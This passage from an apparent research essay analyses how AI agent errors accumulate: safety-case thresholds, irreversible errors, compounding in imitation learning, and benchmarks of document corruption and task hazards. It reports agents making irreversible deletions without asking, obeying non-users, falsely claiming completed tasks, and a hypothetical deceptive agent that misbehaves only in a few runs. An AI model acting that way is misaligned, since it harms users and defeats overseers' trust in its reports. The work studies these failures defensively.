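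If errors in the example are independent, runs average 10 errors each, and about 2 runs in 10 million reach 30. The agent is then like Budolfson's T-shirt printer, whose sales never come near 18,000. Dividing the 1,000 units of harm by 30 errors gives 33 units per error, but adding one more error to a run increases the expected harm by only about 0.0004 units.

Errors in real research are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start of a run may make mistakes throughout the run, and a deceptive agent might behave well in most runs and badly in a few. The table shows how the risk changes if the average error rate stays at 1% but the errors fall in fewer runs.

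| Error rate in each run | Chance that a given run reaches 30 errors | Chance that at least one of ten runs does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in every run | 2 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| 2% in half of runs, none in the rest | 1% | 10% |
| 20% in 5% of runs, none in the rest | 5% | 40% |

In the last row, a bad run contains about 200 errors, so it is almost certain to pass the threshold. The second row is more worrying in practice, because a difference between 0% and 2% would be easy to miss, yet it raises the risk over ten runs from 2 in a million to 10%.

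An average error rate alone guarantees very little. If runs contain 10 errors on average, at most a third of them can contain 30 or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. But an agent that made exactly 30 errors in a random third of its runs, and none in the others, would have a 98% chance of reaching the threshold at least once in ten runs. Developers who knew only the average would need an error rate of 3 in 100 million to guarantee a risk of at most one in a million per run.

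Clustering can also reduce harm, because further errors add none once a run has passed the threshold. If Z were 5 instead of 30, about 97% of runs would reach the threshold with independent errors, but only about 5% would if the errors were concentrated in 5% of runs. Clustering increases the danger when the threshold is well above the usual number of errors, which is the situation a safety case is meant to create.

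Online training can interrupt a bad run only if the update arrives in time. At a 20% error rate, the agent makes its thirtieth error after about 150 decisions, so the latency k must be shorter than that. The debates must also catch the errors, but the safety case mainly concerns the ones they miss. A safety case should therefore limit both the average error rate and the chance that any single run goes badly wrong.

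### Changes in Z and the role of resets

The risk is also very sensitive to the threshold and the error rate, so a modest change in either can eliminate a margin that looks generous. Buhl and colleagues list several "defeaters", meaning possible facts that would undermine their argument. One is that online training might make the agent more capable during deployment, and a more capable agent could need fewer bad actions to sabotage a project. If Z fell from 30 to 20 in the running example, the chance that a run with independent errors reaches it would rise from 2 in 10 million to about 1 in 300. If the error rate instead doubled to 2% in every run while Z stayed at 30, the chance would be about 1 in 50.

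Resetting the datacentre keeps the counts separate. Without resets, the total would grow by about 10 errors per run. If errors are independent, the chance of having reached 30 would be just over half by the end of the third run and about 96% by the end of the fourth. With resets, the chance that any of the ten runs reaches 30 is about 2 in a million. Almost all of the safety in this example comes from the resets, even though they don't make the agent more accurate.

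The resets help only if people carry them out, and Buhl and colleagues suggest regular outside checks that developers are doing so. They also recognise that papers that mislead without being false could cause harm slowly. Finished papers leave the datacentre, so a reset does not remove them from the company's research. If one misleading claim from each run survived, and 30 such claims were enough to misdirect a project, two runs a day would reach that number in 15 days.

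## Irreversible errors and risks that multiply

An irreversible error is one that no later good behaviour can make up for, such as a fatal crash or the deletion of the only copy of a file. Resetting or retraining the system cannot undo it. As *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, a user can notice a chatbot's false statement and ignore it, but an agent with access to tools can act on the same misunderstanding and make a permanent change. Most regret guarantees assume that such errors cannot happen.

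### How standard guarantees assume recovery

Learning algorithms with regret guarantees typically try every option and see what works. This is safe only if no trial can ruin the rest of the run. Liaw and Plaut (2026) explain in *Learning When Not to Learn* that when actions have no lasting effects, a limit on the loss from each action is enough. A long run of good decisions then makes any early mistake negligible.

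When actions have lasting effects, one bad action can lower the reward at every later step. Theorists then usually assume either that someone resets the system at regular intervals, or that the system can reach any state from any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, observe that the second assumption removes all real danger, because the system can recover from every mistake.

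*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which shows what happens without these assumptions. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 unit per step, Hell gives nothing, and a coin toss decides which action leads where. Over 1,000 steps, every strategy loses about 500 units on average, because the agent has to guess its first action and that action determines all later rewards. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both.

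In Christiano's terms, one wrong action here loses nearly T units, so ρ is nearly T. The bound O(ρk√T) is then larger than the most the agent could earn.

### Regret for an agent already in Hell

Some definitions of regret don't capture irreversible errors, because they compare the agent with the best actions available in the states it actually reached and leave out whether other actions would have led to better states. If the agent enters Hell at the first step, no later action earns anything, so its regret for the other 999 steps is zero. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows a separate path. If the mentor goes to Heaven, the agent's regret is 999. Full marginal losses would also reveal the error, since they assign all 999 units to the first action.

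Kosoy finds the same flaw in some guarantees for learning in episodes. These guarantees take a trap the agent entered in an earlier episode as given, so an agent can fall into a trap and still have sublinear regret. Algorithms that achieve such guarantees in a broad enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about agents whose performance, in any computable environment, eventually approaches the best still achievable from their current situation. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because an untested course of action might always lead somewhere better. If no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, then every possible event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or so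 limited that it never again has a real chance of destroying itself.

### The product of survival chances

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply payoffs across rounds instead of adding up losses. They count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. This holds even if the rounds are not independent, because each payoff is conditional on the earlier rounds.

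If μ_t is the payoff of the agent's action in round t, and μ_t^m is the payoff of the action a mentor would have taken, then

Regret(T) = (μ₁^m × … × μ_T^m) − (μ₁ × … × μ_T).

The usual goal is sublinear regret, which means that average regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Plaut and colleagues aim for subconstant regret, which means that total regret tends to zero as T grows.

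Suppose the risk of catastrophe at step t is 0.01/√t. The average risk per step is about 0.0002 over the first 10,000 steps and 0.00002 over the first million, and it tends to zero as the steps increase. The chance of surviving every step also tends to zero, as the first row of the table shows.

| Risk at step t | Survival after 10,000 steps | Survival after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01/√t | 14% | 2 in a billion |
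| 0.01/t | 91% | 87% |
| 0.01/t² | 98.4% | 98.4% |

For small risks, the chance of survival is about e^(−H), where H is the sum of the risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, gives the example of a 1% risk each month for a year, which makes H 0.12 and the chance of catastrophe about 11%. As long as no single step is certain to be fatal, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the risks have a finite sum. The risks in the last row never add up to more than 0.0165. Those in the middle row have no finite sum, but they accumulate so slowly that halving the chance of survival takes about 10³⁰ times as many steps. For a deployment of known length, the size of H matters more than whether it eventually becomes infinite.

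Adding up the risks of an irreparable loss overestimates the chance that it happens. Two independent risks of 10% give a 19% chance of catastrophe, not 20%, because the loss can happen only once. The sum therefore errs on the side of caution, and the mistake is to look only at the average risk per step. An average of 0.02% looks tiny, but over 10,000 steps the risks add up to 200% and leave only a 14% chance of survival.

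Recent oversight methods can also have guarantees about averages. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method in which several weaker overseers score an agent's possible actions, and an action is penalised if its scores differ from those of a cautious default. The penalty becomes stricter after each recorded loss and relaxes after safe actions. This keeps the long-run average loss close to a chosen target, even in adversarial conditions. A target of 1% allows about ten violations in 1,000 actions, which may be acceptable for minor breaches of a rule. If each action instead had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving all 1,000 would be about 4 in 100,000. The method also needs failures to learn from, and after a catastrophe there would be no later actions to correct.

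Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, reaches a related conclusion about agents that alter files or databases. Sending such an agent more queries does not guarantee a good enough result if every route to the goal repeatedly risks making the goal unreachable.

### The limits of asking a mentor

An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot solve the Heaven or Hell problem, so Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor for help, as an AI doctor might ask a supervising human doctor. The mentor follows a fixed policy, not necessarily the best one, and when asked, shows the action it would take for the current input. The agent never observes its payoffs, since people can see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was. The goal is for the agent to achieve subconstant regret while the share of rounds in which it asks for help tends to zero.

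The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. The paper assumes local generalisation, which means that the mentor's action for one input is almost as good for a similar input. Let π^m(x) be the mentor's action for input x, and let x′ be another input. Then for some constant L,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L × (the distance between x and x′).

Even with both a mentor and local generalisation, the problem cannot be solved in general. If an algorithm asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

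The proof spreads the danger over many decisions, each with a small risk. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other is safe at the edges of the section but has a risk of up to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Learning the safe action in one section tells the agent nothing about the others. If the agent makes a million decisions and asks for help 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to 11.25, which leaves the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival.

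### Few mistakes, each at low risk

The proof relies on a mentor whose behaviour can become more complicated without limit. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. A policy that takes one action below a cut-off and another above it qualifies, provided the inputs do not cluster too tightly.

The algorithm has two parts. The first limits the number of mistakes using a version of Hedge, a standard method that gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following and lowers the weights of policies that don't match the mentor's answers. The second limits the risk from each mistake by having the agent ask for help with unfamiliar inputs. Before acting, the agent looks for an earlier query with a similar input in which the mentor chose the action the agent now proposes. If it finds none, it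 asks the mentor.

If n numbers describe each input, total regret over T decisions is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T. For n = 1, the number of mistakes grows as T^(1/3), while the risk from each shrinks as T^(−2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that makes a million decisions asks for help about 100,000 times and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total of 1%. Over a billion decisions, the total risk would be 0.1%.

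Although risk can only accumulate as a run continues, a longer run is safer because the agent knows T in advance and uses a stricter standard of similarity when it has more decisions to make.

### Earning reward in irreversible environments

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve very little. Plaut and colleagues extended the result in their 2025 paper to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with irreversible changes, infinitely many states and no resets. The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

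The first reduction takes an ordinary learning algorithm, which sees the correct action after every round, and turns it into one that learns only from a random sample of rounds. The second makes the new algorithm ask for help in unfamiliar states, so that it avoids catastrophe. The third leaves the algorithm unchanged and is a proof that it also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

The last step works because an agent that stays on the mentor's path loses little reward at most. Suppose the agent's decisions together have at most a 1% chance of taking it off that path. Even if it earned nothing after leaving, its expected loss over T steps would be at most about T/100. If the chance of leaving the path tends to zero as T grows, the expected loss divided by T also tends to zero.

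Regret and the number of queries then both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Sublinear regret is a strong enough goal here because the mentor follows a separate path, so an agent with any fixed chance of falling into Hell early on would have regret proportional to T.

### Abstaining when no mentor is available

As the number of AI systems grows, it may be impractical to give each one a human mentor. Liaw and Plaut therefore study an agent that cannot ask for help but can always abstain, for a reward of zero. Otherwise, it commits to a policy that works well on familiar inputs. Committing can earn at most 1 unit but lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with the distance from the most familiar input.

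One theorem shows that the agent must be cautious, because an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Another shows that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if every input is very far from familiar ones, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether committing would help.

The proposed algorithm never commits outside a trusted region with a radius of ln T, where T is the number of rounds. It divides this region into small cubes and keeps committing in each cube until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful there. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so if losses grow by 1 unit per unit of distance, no experiment can lose much more than 14 units. The algorithm has sublinear regret when inputs come independently from a fixed distribution.

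This result covers a milder kind of irreversibility than Heaven or Hell. A loss of 1,000 units ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but is minor in a run of a million, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the errors in their setting are irreparable only for a fixed number of rounds T. The result also requires abstaining to be safe, which it would not be for a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes a similar point about pausing AI development, which removes the danger of training a stronger model but not the danger from the level of capability already reached.

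### Earlier work by Kosoy and by Cohen and Hutter

The agent in Kosoy's 2019 paper also asks for help, but it starts with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and advisor. It delegates a decision unless every hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that its preferred action is safe. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have some minimum chance of taking the best action. The agent can therefore learn to outperform its advisor, whereas the later results guarantee only that the agent will match its mentor.

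Kosoy's bounds are much better if we ignore constants. With a horizon of about 10,000 steps, regret is then around 1,000 units and the agent delegates only about ten times. But the constants grow with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. For 100 hypotheses that is a factor of 1,000, which makes the regret bound useless at this horizon. The proof also requires a finite number of states, while a real agent may never see exactly the same situation twice.

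Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow far more general environments. Their agent collects the most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers tends to zero.

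According to the main safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. For any such event, the agent's beliefs include a model that matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence from before the event can refute this model. If β is high enough that the agent takes this model into account, it will choose a different action or defer to the mentor.

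The chance of failure over the agent's whole lifetime is at most 1 − β divided by the probability the agent initially gives to the model. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, then β = 0.99999 limits the chance of failure to 1%. The guarantee covers traps that nobody has thought of, but Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that computing the agent's decisions is intractable except with very simple models. Their performance result also compares the agent and mentor only from the states the agent reaches, and it doesn't cover how long the agent takes to perform well.

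### Mentors, similarity and dimension in practice

Low regret makes an agent only about as safe as its mentor. An agent that copies its mentor perfectly has zero regret, but if each action has a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, its chance of surviving a million decisions is about 5 in 100,000. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application if no mentor is almost always safe.

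A mentor who is safe when acting may be less reliable as a monitor. Cohen and Hutter warn that someone who would never wander into a complicated failure might still not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. Their own agent's safety comes from its pessimism, not from the mentor spotting danger. The mentor's role is to demonstrate useful actions that the agent would be too cautious to try.

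The similarity measure is harder to provide. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually imply a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would mislead the agent. Their agent needs exact distances to earlier queries, though it does not need to know how to represent each situation. They compare having these distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

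The guarantees also weaken quickly as n grows. By the same rough calculation as before, the 2024 theorem needs a million decisions to bring total risk down to 1% when n = 1, and 10⁴² decisions when n = 10. With a million decisions and n = 10, the agent would ask for help about 72% of the time, and the regret bound in the 2025 paper would allow it to lose about half of the possible reward. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so the theorems can give practical assurance only if a few of those numbers capture everything relevant to safety.

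Current agents often fail to ask for confirmation even when the danger is easy to see. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash carried out an irreversible mass deletion without asking and reported it as a success. In another case, a $5 million transfer failed only because of a lack of funds. Even an agent that recognises a problem may go ahead. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that matched more than one record. In one set of runs where Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, 63% of its final messages mentioned the other match, but by then the user could no longer choose between them.

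Developers can instead build the request for help into the software around the agent. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. Over-correction fell by about 72% when a gate held back destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence or a user confirmed a second time. This approach requires a list of irreversible actions, which is much easier to provide than a general measure of similarity.

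A reduction of that size would help but not be enough for a long deployment. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an irreparable loss, the chance of avoiding such a loss over 10,000 actions is about 5 in 100,000. Cutting the risk of every action by 72% raises that chance to about 6%.

### Slow damage without a single catastrophe

The product of the payoffs describes a catastrophe that either happens or does not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could permanently lose meaningful agency through gradual institutional change, without a separate catastrophe. If no event in any round counts as a catastrophe, every payoff is 1 and the product is also 1, however much people lose in the end.

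An additive version of the model fits such cases better. Plaut and colleagues suggest reading its regret as the total irreversible damage, and the same subconstant bounds apply. By the rough calculation for n = 1, the extra damage over a million decisions would be about 1% of the most damage one decision could do.

That conclusion still depends on local generalisation, which is doubtful when harm has a threshold. Suppose again that 30 misleading papers are enough to misdirect a project. The thirtieth may look like the twenty-ninth, so an agent that compares only the papers will treat it as equally safe. Developers could include the number of earlier papers in the description of each situation, but they would have to know that the number matters. And if the mentor would also have released all 30, the agent's regret is zero even though the project is misdirected.

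Cohen and Hutter's theorem can cover this case in principle, because an event in their framework may depend on the whole history. Releasing a thirtieth misleading paper is therefore unprecedented even if 29 came before it. The agent would need enough information to determine, in principle, which papers were misleading. The guarantee would not apply if the mentor released the thirtieth.

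## Errors that cause further errors in long chains of work

A reversible error can still do a lot of harm if it leads a system into situations it handles badly. A self-driving car trained only on good drivers has few examples of how the road looks from halfway onto the verge. If it drifts slightly, its view becomes less like its training data, so it steers worse and drifts further. A well-known theorem covers chains of this kind in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's demonstrations.

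### Why the loss can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. A short version of the argument runs as follows:

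1. Until its first error, the learner meets the same situations as the expert. The chance that it makes any error during the task is therefore at most Tε.
2. After the first error, the learner may be in situations it never saw in training and may get every remaining step wrong. That costs at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10 units. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected loss would be 0.1 units.

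Some tasks come within a factor of about two of this limit. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the items are zeros and ones, each should repeat the last, and the model copies wrongly 0.1% of the time, then one slip makes all later items wrong until a second slip reverses it. By the formula for this case, an average of 4.7 items are wrong in a sequence of 100, and nearly half are wrong in a sequence of 10,000. A developer who always supplied the correct previous item would measure an error rate of 0.1% at any length.

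### How DAgger restores linear growth

The quadratic bound arises because developers measure the learner's errors in situations the expert encounters, but then run the learner in situations its own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), that removes this mismatch. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, then runs that policy and records the situations that come up. The expert says what to do in each one, and the algorithm adds those answers to the dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far. After several rounds, the dataset includes examples of the expert steering back from the verge as well as driving in the lane.

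Let u be the largest extra cost of a single error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself meets. By the same telescoping sum as in Christiano's argument, each error adds at most u, so

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where J is expected total cost, π is the learner's policy and π* is the expert's. If the expert could always return the car to its lane at a cost of 5 units, the limit in the earlier example would be 0.5 units instead of 10.

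The constant u is Christiano's stakes bound ρ, with the expert as the aligned counterpart. The term uTε matches the error term ρε′T in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Online training plays the same role in Christiano's argument as DAgger does here, correcting the system in situations that its own errors created. Neither method helps with irreversible errors, because u can then be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. Both also need someone outside the system to supply the right answers, and a model retrained on its own output would have no such source.

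DAgger's guarantee requires roughly uT rounds of training and assumes a strongly convex loss. The error rate is then close to that of the best available policy on the collected data. That rate may still be high if no available policy can copy the expert in unusual situations.

### Learning from demonstrations alone

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the choice of loss function explains much of the disadvantage that recorded demonstrations seemed to have, under the quadratic bound, compared with an expert who answers questions during training. Older analyses limited the error rate per step, then multiplied it by T to limit the chance of any departure from the expert in a whole run. Foster and colleagues instead used the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models, which penalises a learner for giving a low probability to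 the expert's actual choice. They proved that this loss directly limits the chance of any departure during the run, without the factor of T.

Over 100 steps, an error rate of 1% per step allows a loss of up to 100 units, the most that can be lost. A 1% chance of any departure during the whole run allows an expected loss of only 1 unit. The quadratic bound, which grows with the square of the number of steps, still holds if all we know about a learner is its error rate per step.

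The improved result requires a learner that can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, and an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the loss once the researchers scaled rewards to task length. Experiments with language generation gave similar but less clear results.

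Language models often fail the first condition, for example when a small model learns to imitate a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then grow with length again. Even if one available model is close to the target, training on one token at a time may select another whose squared distance from the target is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the text. No training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this in general. Other methods can, but the known one requires too much computation to be practical.

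Robots face a worse problem, because their actions vary continuously. An error of one millionth that doubled at every step would reach 1 after 20 steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such exponential growth can occur even in systems where small disturbances would normally die out. It affects learners with smooth, deterministic policies, and a robot can often avoid it by committing to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on this result and argues that a better learning procedure alone cannot solve the problem.

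### The claim that long chains must fail

A popular argument is more pessimistic and uses simpler mathematics. If each step fails with probability e, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. With a 1% error rate, the chance of success is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Rohatgi and colleagues cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have speculated that compounding error fundamentally limits models that generate text token by token.

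The formula is correct if every error is fatal and each step has the same independent chance of error. Most real work tolerates some errors, because people and AI systems can correct them. If a coding agent runs tests that catch and repair 99% of its errors, its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 90%. The repairs must be very reliable, however, because catching and repairing 90% of errors raises the chance to only 37%.

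Many steps also don't matter much. If only one step in 20 can ruin the result, a chain of 1,000 steps has 50 dangerous ones, and an agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 61% chance of success. Uneven error rates also raise the chance of success for the same average error rate. An agent with a per-step error rate of 2% on half of its tasks and zero on the rest completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the rate is 1% on all of them.

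Even taken literally, the formula doesn't set a fixed limit on the length of work an agent can complete. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that a small gain in accuracy on short-task benchmarks can hide a large gain in the length of work a model can complete.

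Sinha and colleagues also found evidence on the other side when they gave models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. Models became more likely to make mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes, and the length of the context did not fully explain the effect. The effect was no weaker in larger models, but it was weaker in models that reasoned before answering.

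The formula (1 − e)^n gives the chance of no errors at all, which depends only on the error rate before the first error, so this finding doesn't make it too optimistic. The finding does weaken the reply that errors can be corrected, because there are more of them to correct. If a model's error rate rises from 1% to 5% after its first mistake and stays there, it makes about 2.5 errors in 100 steps on average, instead of 1.

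Errors can pass between agents too. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which a main agent can give parts of a job to sub-agents, GPT-5.6-Sol completed some tasks alone but failed them with delegation, most often because a sub-agent's failure carried over into the rest of the work.

### Measuring damage to documents

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors build up when people hand long editing jobs to AI. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each edit comes with a second instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. A program for each field compares the content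 before and after, ignoring harmless changes such as 200 g becoming 0.2 kg.

Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, each in a fresh session. On average, the models lost half of the content. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost about 25%, but 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code without loss. Scores after one round trip were a poor guide to scores after ten. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after one round trip, but 48.3% and 64.1% after ten.

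Basic tools for handling files and running code made the results worse by an average of 6 percentage points across four models. However, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools, but gives no figures for the improvement.

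### Whether the damage compounds

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. Damage carries over from one edit to the next, but it compounds only if it also makes later errors more likely or worse. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after the first round trip and 71.5% after ten. If every round trip had destroyed the same share of the remaining content, it would have kept only about 56% (0.943¹⁰) after ten.

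| Model | Kept after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

All 19 models finished above this baseline. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip but only 0.8% of what remained in the tenth. Among the stronger models, GPT 5 comes closest to a counterexample. It lost 8.5% in the first round trip and about 11.5% of what remained in each of the next two, but then its losses slowed too.

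Repetition probably explains part of the slowdown. Most document sets had fewer than ten edits, so later round trips reused earlier edits. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when it repeated a single edit ten times, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. But every set had at least five edits, so none repeated in the first five round trips, and GPT 5.4's loss had already fallen to 3.2% of the remaining content by the fifth.

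Differences between documents could explain much of the rest. Suppose a third of the documents lose 17.1% of their remaining content in every round trip and the others lose nothing. The average is then 94.3% after one round trip and 72% after ten, very close to GPT 5.4's results. Each document's loss rate stays constant, but the average falls more slowly over time because the fragile documents have less content left to lose. This example is too simple, since its average would level off at 67%. GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7% when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, so the other documents must lose some content too.

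The results therefore allow for some compounding within individual documents, which the averages could hide. Laban and colleagues note that early errors can make a later edit impossible by removing the content it needs. They also point to the growing effect of document size. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten, a fivefold increase, whereas simple addition would have given a tenfold one. Their evidence on irrelevant documents is more suggestive of compounding. Including these lowered GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and 6.3 after ten, which is more than a tenfold increase, although for GPT 5.1 the loss only doubled. A more direct test would give a model the same edit to make on a clean and a damaged copy of one document.

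A few large failures caused most of the damage. Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss, and for at least 80% in every model. This supports the reply that only some steps matter, and it suggests that checks after each edit could prevent much of the harm. The checks would need to cover the content in detail, because the strongest models mostly altered material instead of deleting it, and alterations are harder to notice.

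The score also covers only the document itself. If a company pays its suppliers from a corrupted ledger, the harm may be far greater than the share of corrupted entries. But the 25% figure is probably too high for the strongest models in use by late 2026. The newest models tested date from early that year, and the tested versions of GPT 4o, which kept 14.7%, and GPT 5.4 are only 16 months apart.

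### Four hazards that cost less together

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) is a different test of how failures combine, using more recent models. Lia and Dipta took 618 tasks in simulated apps, with goals such as changing a password or making a payment, and added as many as four hazards to each. They ran 16 models on the original tasks, on versions with one hazard, and on versions with all the hazards that fitted the task.

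| Hazard | Average pass rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 0 |
| Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task | 37.7% | 31.8 |
| Text in a record asks for an unrelated action | 62.8% | 6.7 |
| Text asks for a change in an app outside the task | 53.6% | 15.9 |
| An action returns an error without showing whether it took effect | 56.6% | 12.9 |
| All together | 31.3% | 38.2 |

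The separate losses add up to 67.3 points, which would leave a pass rate of about 2%. This sum counts a task more than once if several hazards would each break it. If the hazards broke tasks independently, the averages imply that about 21% of tasks would still succeed. The measured rate was higher still, at 31.3%, and Lia and Dipta found that all 16 models did better than independence would predict. This is probably because different hazards often break the same tasks.

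For some of the strongest models, all the hazards together did less damage than one of them alone, a request from someone other than the user. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.6% of tasks with only that hazard and 56.0% with all of them, while GPT-6 astra passed 66.7% and 72.5%. Across all the models, agents obeyed the other person over the user in 43.1% of runs with that hazard alone, but in 36.5% with all of them. Several odd requests at once may make an agent more cautious.

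Even when combined hazards lower the pass rate by less than the sum of their separate effects, the harm may not be less than the sum of the separate harms. An agent that sends a password to a stranger and pays the wrong person in the same task has failed only one task. Some failures may also require a combination of hazards, since up to 18.9% of those recorded with all the hazards present appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. Agents falsely claimed to have finished the task or taken some action in 27.4% of runs without hazards and 61.4% of runs with all of them. A person or another agent who relies on such a claim may build further work on a task that was never completed.

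## Feedback that locks in early mistakes

Some mistakes spread only within a single task, but others change the data a system later learns from, so retraining can repeat them instead of correcting them. Such processes are path-dependent, and a simple game with coloured balls shows how much their early steps can affect the outcome.

### The Pólya urn

The urn game named after the mathematician George Pólya starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it to the urn with another of the same colour. Each draw makes the drawn colour more likely next time, much as often-cited papers attract further citations.

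The share of red balls eventually settles, but nobody can predict where. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to have gained zero, one or two red balls, and after any number of draws, every possible number of added red balls is equally likely. In the long run, a share near 5% is as likely as a share near 50%.

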